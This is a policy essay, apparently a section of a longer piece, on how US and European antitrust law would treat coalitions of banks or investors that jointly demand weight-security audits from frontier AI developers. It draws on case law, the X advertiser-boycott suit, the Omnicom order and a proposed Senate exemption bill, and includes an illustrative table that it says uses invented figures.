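US courts judge agreements in two main ways, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. They treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A developer suing over a boycott would much prefer the *per se* test, because it wouldn't have to show that the boycott made the market less competitive.

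### Which test would apply to the banks?

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), about 100 office-supply shops bought their stock through a cooperative. The cooperative expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without an explanation or a hearing, and Pacific sued. The Supreme Court refused to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because buying together can lower costs. Pacific first had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete.

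The boycotts that the Court had condemned automatically mostly involved companies trying to hurt competitors by cutting them off from suppliers or customers. Twenty banks that stop buying from an AI developer aren't trying to hurt another bank, so a court would probably weigh the boycott's effects before deciding whether it was legal. This is less certain if the group includes Microsoft, which sells its own models and would gain if a rival developer lost customers. Cloud providers such as Microsoft have the most power over frontier developers, but including them in a boycott would also carry the most legal risk.

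*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a standards body, the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many US states and cities adopt as law. The association was about to approve plastic pipes for carrying electrical wires. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel pipes, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued and won.

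The Supreme Court noted that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Courts usually tolerate such agreements because standards can help buyers, but only if the standard-setting body's procedures stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result. If the leading developers' planned testing body let them write tests that only they could pass, a smaller rival could make the same complaint as the maker of plastic pipes. A bank that adopted those tests without helping to write them would face less legal risk than the developers, though it should still check how the body made its decisions.

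Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it forbade its members to compete on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because the argument assumed that competition itself was the problem. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* concludes that public safety justifications do badly even under the rule of reason. The banks would therefore do better to argue that their audit improves competition. Most customers can't tell which developer protects its weights well, and a common test would let developers compete on that protection.

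### The European guidelines

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors give companies clearer limits. Joint purchasing, which includes negotiating terms together, is unlikely to raise competition concerns if the group's share is no more than 15% in both the market where it buys and the market where it sells.

The first limit might not prevent an effective coalition. If Anthropic could replace 90% of the banks' business, they would need to spend about $4 billion a year with it to get the audit. That is about 6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, and a smaller share of total customer spending on frontier AI. The second limit is harder to meet, because a country's largest banks may together hold far more than 15% of its deposits or loans. A coalition of a bank, an airline, a carmaker and a drug company would avoid this problem, since its members hardly compete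 with one another.

The guidelines also treat standards fairly leniently if anyone affected can take part in setting them, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and companies can access the standard on fair terms. A separate chapter covers sustainability agreements, which can address human rights and social aims as well as the environment. A sustainability standard is unlikely to raise concerns if, among other conditions, companies can exceed it and it either covers no more than 20% of the market or causes no significant rise in prices or fall in quality.

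It isn't clear whether protection against AI catastrophes would count as sustainability. Even if it does, an agreement that restricts competition must give consumers in the affected market a fair share of the benefits. The guidelines let companies count benefits to society only where the people who benefit substantially overlap with those consumers. If stronger security for model weights mainly protects hospitals that never buy the model, the banks may struggle to meet this condition. European law may therefore give little weight to preventing harm to outsiders, as the banks' own budgets do.

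### GARM

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) is the closest precedent for a coalition of AI buyers. The World Federation of Advertisers set it up in 2019, with members including Unilever, Mars, Procter & Gamble and Mastercard. Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit* describes it as an organisation advertisers used to bargain for safety standards from the platforms where they advertise.

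GARM published a shared list of harmful content, such as terrorism and hate speech, that advertisements shouldn't support. Its members could then ask every platform the same questions. Like large buyers of AI, they were major customers of a few powerful suppliers, and they wanted a common standard that covered how the suppliers ran their whole service.

Many advertisers left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, renamed it X and loosened its content rules. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, and later several advertisers, accusing them of withholding billions of dollars in an illegal boycott. Its complaint said that advertisers who jointly dictate safety standards bypass "the competitive process", according to Dagens' *US court dismisses X lawsuit as advertiser tensions deepen*. The advertisers replied that each had decided separately, because Musk had fired the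 staff who kept the site suitable for their brands.

GARM closed within days of the lawsuit. The federation said the allegations had misconstrued GARM's purpose and drained its money.

The advertisers won on 26 March 2026, when Judge Jane Boyle, in Texas, dismissed the case and barred X from filing it again. She found that X hadn't suffered the kind of harm that competition law exists to prevent, even if it had lost revenue or cut its prices. Business Standard's *Elon Musk's X loses case alleging advertiser boycott of its platform* quotes her reasoning that X hadn't alleged that the boycott would help a rival platform "corner the supply market" for online advertising space. According to Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, she wrote that X's only complaint was that its customers "collectively chose X's competitors over X".

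This reasoning would help the twenty banks a great deal. If they all moved from one developer to two audited rivals, the first developer's complaint would closely resemble X's. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports that X's claims would have failed even if they were true, so Boyle didn't need to decide whether the advertisers had agreed among themselves.

However, the ruling comes from a single trial judge, and X has appealed. It also doesn't bind the government in the same way, because a federal agency can challenge an agreement without showing its own loss. X settled with the federation in July 2026, and Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026) reports that the federation promised not to revive GARM or start anything similar. X still wants to sue the individual companies. Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott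 Suit* reports that Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal.

The advertisers have won in court so far, but their group had closed more than a year and a half before the ruling. A coalition of AI buyers should therefore expect to need enough money to survive a lawsuit, as well as a good legal argument. It would also face wealthier opponents than most buyers do. A frontier developer could easily afford to sue twenty banks, while a garment factory in Bangladesh was unlikely ever to sue Walmart in a US court over the Alliance's suspensions.

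### The Omnicom order

The FTC restricted similar conduct when it reviewed a merger. In June 2025 it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic, on the condition that Omnicom didn't agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Individual clients could still tell Omnicom where they wanted their advertisements to appear.

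Because Omnicom accepted the FTC's order so that it could complete its purchase, no court tested the agency's theory. The order still shows how a US regulator distinguishes a customer's own choice from a choice an intermediary makes for many customers. If twenty banks hired a consultant to keep a list of approved developers, each bank would face less antitrust risk if it gave its own instructions and could ignore the list.

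The order also concerned political views, which suggests that a standard's subject affects its legal risk. A rule about misinformation or bias in a model's answers would probably attract the FTC's attention much sooner than a rule about protecting weights from theft, so the banks have a good reason to leave out the first kind of rule.

### Texas v. BlackRock

Investors face a similar case. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, asset managers that own large stakes in many competing companies. The states claim that the three used their shares in coal producers and their membership of climate groups to press the producers to mine less coal, and that this raised electricity prices. The asset managers deny this and say that minority shareholders who don't run the companies couldn't have caused such a cut.

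The states rely on the Sherman Act, under which they must show an agreement, and the Clayton Act. The Clayton Act prohibits buying shares if doing so may substantially lessen competition, but it exempts investors who buy purely as an investment. An investor that uses its shares to change how competing companies operate could lose this exemption. In May 2025, the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement that supported the states on important points.

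In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage he had to assume that the states' claims were true, so he didn't decide whether the asset managers had broken the law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the Texas attorney general's office in November 2026. If the case is still undecided when the new attorney general takes over, Texas, the lead plaintiff, could drop out or settle, though the other states could continue without it.

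The case poses more risk to investors who want developers to slow down than to those who want an audit. Holding back a model reduces what customers can buy, much as closing a mine reduces the supply of coal. A plaintiff would certainly point out that a common owner also loses less than other shareholders when one developer's delay sends customers to another. An audit of weight security doesn't limit how much AI a developer sells, unless it costs enough to raise prices. Investors could reduce the risk further by asking each developer separately and not passing one developer's plans to another.

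### The dispute over AI developers

Most of the public argument about AI and competition law is about developers. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September 2026 that the company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He cited airlines as companies that help each other with safety. Dario Amodei has called for a narrow waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

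The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. According to NDTV Profit, he thought the companies were asking for barriers to entry and said, "That sure sounds like moat digging". Cohere raised much the same objection to the developers' testing body. This objection applies less to a standard that customers write, because the banks gain nothing from having fewer developers to choose from.

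Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because some forms of cooperation are legally much riskier than others. Developers have shared some safety research for years, but in a joint pause, rivals would be agreeing to produce less. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation that courts would allow. Just Security's article gives an example from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. He testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on their models' outputs.

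This evidence comes mostly from companies that would benefit from an exemption, and a developer can use the law as an excuse for not cooperating. Still, lawyers have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner but not yet chair, voted against the withdrawal, so Felstead thinks the FTC might be willing to write new guidelines.

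Felstead suggests three main improvements:

- Congress could extend a law that protects joint research. At present it guarantees that courts will weigh the effects of qualifying projects, and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output.
- Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.
- The agencies could publish guidance that covers AI safety, or review specific plans in advance.

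Guidance would do little about the two lawsuits described above. It explains what the federal agencies intend to do, but it doesn't stop a private company such as X, or a state such as Texas, from suing. A law passed by Congress would give much better protection.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth considered using against Anthropic, already provides a stronger exemption. It lets the president start a voluntary agreement between competitors, which the attorney general must approve. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the Trump administration has used this power for munitions and nuclear energy. Banks could ask for a similar agreement, but they would need the help of a president who has rejected limits on AI.

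### Would the Banks and Schiff bill protect customers?

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. Just Security's article makes the case for it, although its authors had proposed similar legislation and gave the sponsors advice. The bill lists the risks it covers, including theft of models by hostile countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of human control over an AI system. It would then protect two kinds of cooperation:

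1. Two or more "non-Federal entities" could share information or assistance about these risks.
2. They could also agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, if they first notified the Justice Department.

The term "non-Federal entities" comes from the 2015 cybersecurity law, where it includes any private company. The bill would therefore cover banks and investors, even though its sponsors mostly talk about developers. Twenty banks that shared an audit of how a developer protects its weights would have a good claim to the first protection.

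A joint refusal to buy is a harder case because the bill explicitly excludes boycotts from its first protection but not from its second. If the banks agreed not to use a developer's models until it fixed a serious security problem, they could argue that they were limiting the "use" of AI, which the second protection allows. But the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal, without any exception. A bank's lawyers would be unlikely to rely on a gap that the bill's sponsors don't seem to have intended.

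Other conditions would also cause trouble for buyers:

- **Purpose.** Reducing the listed risks must be the exclusive purpose, apart from an insubstantial part. Banks that also negotiated a discount or a longer notice period before a model's withdrawal would probably lose the protection.
- **Proof.** The banks would have to prove that they met the conditions, so a developer could still take them to court.
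- **Side effects.** A court could stop their agreement if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. This might happen if the banks left a developer over weight security and moved to models whose weights anyone can download.

The bill suits developer-level safeguards better than product-level ones, because its list includes theft of weights and loss of control but not data retention or reliable service. This is the opposite of the usual pattern, in which customers most easily get protections for themselves.

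The bill's future is uncertain. NDTV Profit, citing an unnamed person, reports that the sponsors' proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described the exemption as something senators had secured earlier in the year, so it may not have survived. The defence bill had also stalled. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a vote to begin the Senate debate failed in July, and by 1 December lawmakers were still pressing for additions to the year-end version.

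### Four ways to act together

The twenty banks could organise themselves in four ways, starting with the one that carries the least legal risk.

Banks could make separate decisions based on a public standard. An independent body would publish the test, and each bank would choose whether to require it, without telling the others its decision.

Banks could share an audit of a developer. They would split the cost and all read the report, but each would decide alone what to do if the developer failed the audit. The report shouldn't include the developer's prices or any bank's plans.

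The banks' lawyers could draft the audit requirement together and publish it as a model clause, which each bank could use, change or ignore. The legal risk grows if the banks promise one another to use it, because they would then be agreeing on purchasing terms.

Finally, they could agree to refuse. All twenty sign a promise to stop buying from any developer that fails.

Under the earlier figures, the developer loses $25 million in profit for each bank that leaves and would spend $200 million to comply, so the threat should make it comply only if it expects to lose more than eight banks. The number of banks that leave under each design is invented, except for the twenty that have promised to leave.

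| Design | Legal risk in the US | Banks expected to leave | Loss if no sales replaced | Loss if 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions on a public standard | Low | 4 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Shared audit | Low to medium | 6 | $150 million | $15 million |
| Joint model clause | Medium | 9 | $225 million | $23 million |
| Agreed refusal to buy | High | 20 | $500 million | $50 million |

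If the banks don't promise to leave, the developer can hope that most will stay. Only the last two designs make it comply, and the model clause barely does. If the developer can replace 90% of the lost sales, none of the designs works. At present, the banks would therefore take the greatest legal risk for a threat that would probably fail.

A company that wins a US antitrust case can recover three times its loss, and can usually collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. If the developer won a case over a $500 million loss, the banks would owe $1.5 billion. Even a 5% chance of this would cost them $75 million on average, or $3.75 million each, compared with the $500,000 a year that better isolation saved each bank in the earlier example of careless testing.

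The safer designs can still work when each bank has its own reason to drop a developer that fails an audit. In Caro and colleagues' model, both buyers reject a supplier that fails because keeping it would cost them more than dropping it, so neither needs a promise from the other. A shared audit might therefore be enough for a safeguard that protects the banks' own data. For weight security, where most of the harm may fall on outsiders, each bank would be tempted to renew its contract despite a bad report. The banks most need a binding promise for safeguards that benefit other people, but European law is least likely to count those benefits in the agreement's favor.

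Buyers or investors could ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement before they sign it, and the department would tell them whether it intends to challenge it. According to Just Security's article, this often takes months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. The delay matters much less for banks whose contracts don't expire until next year.
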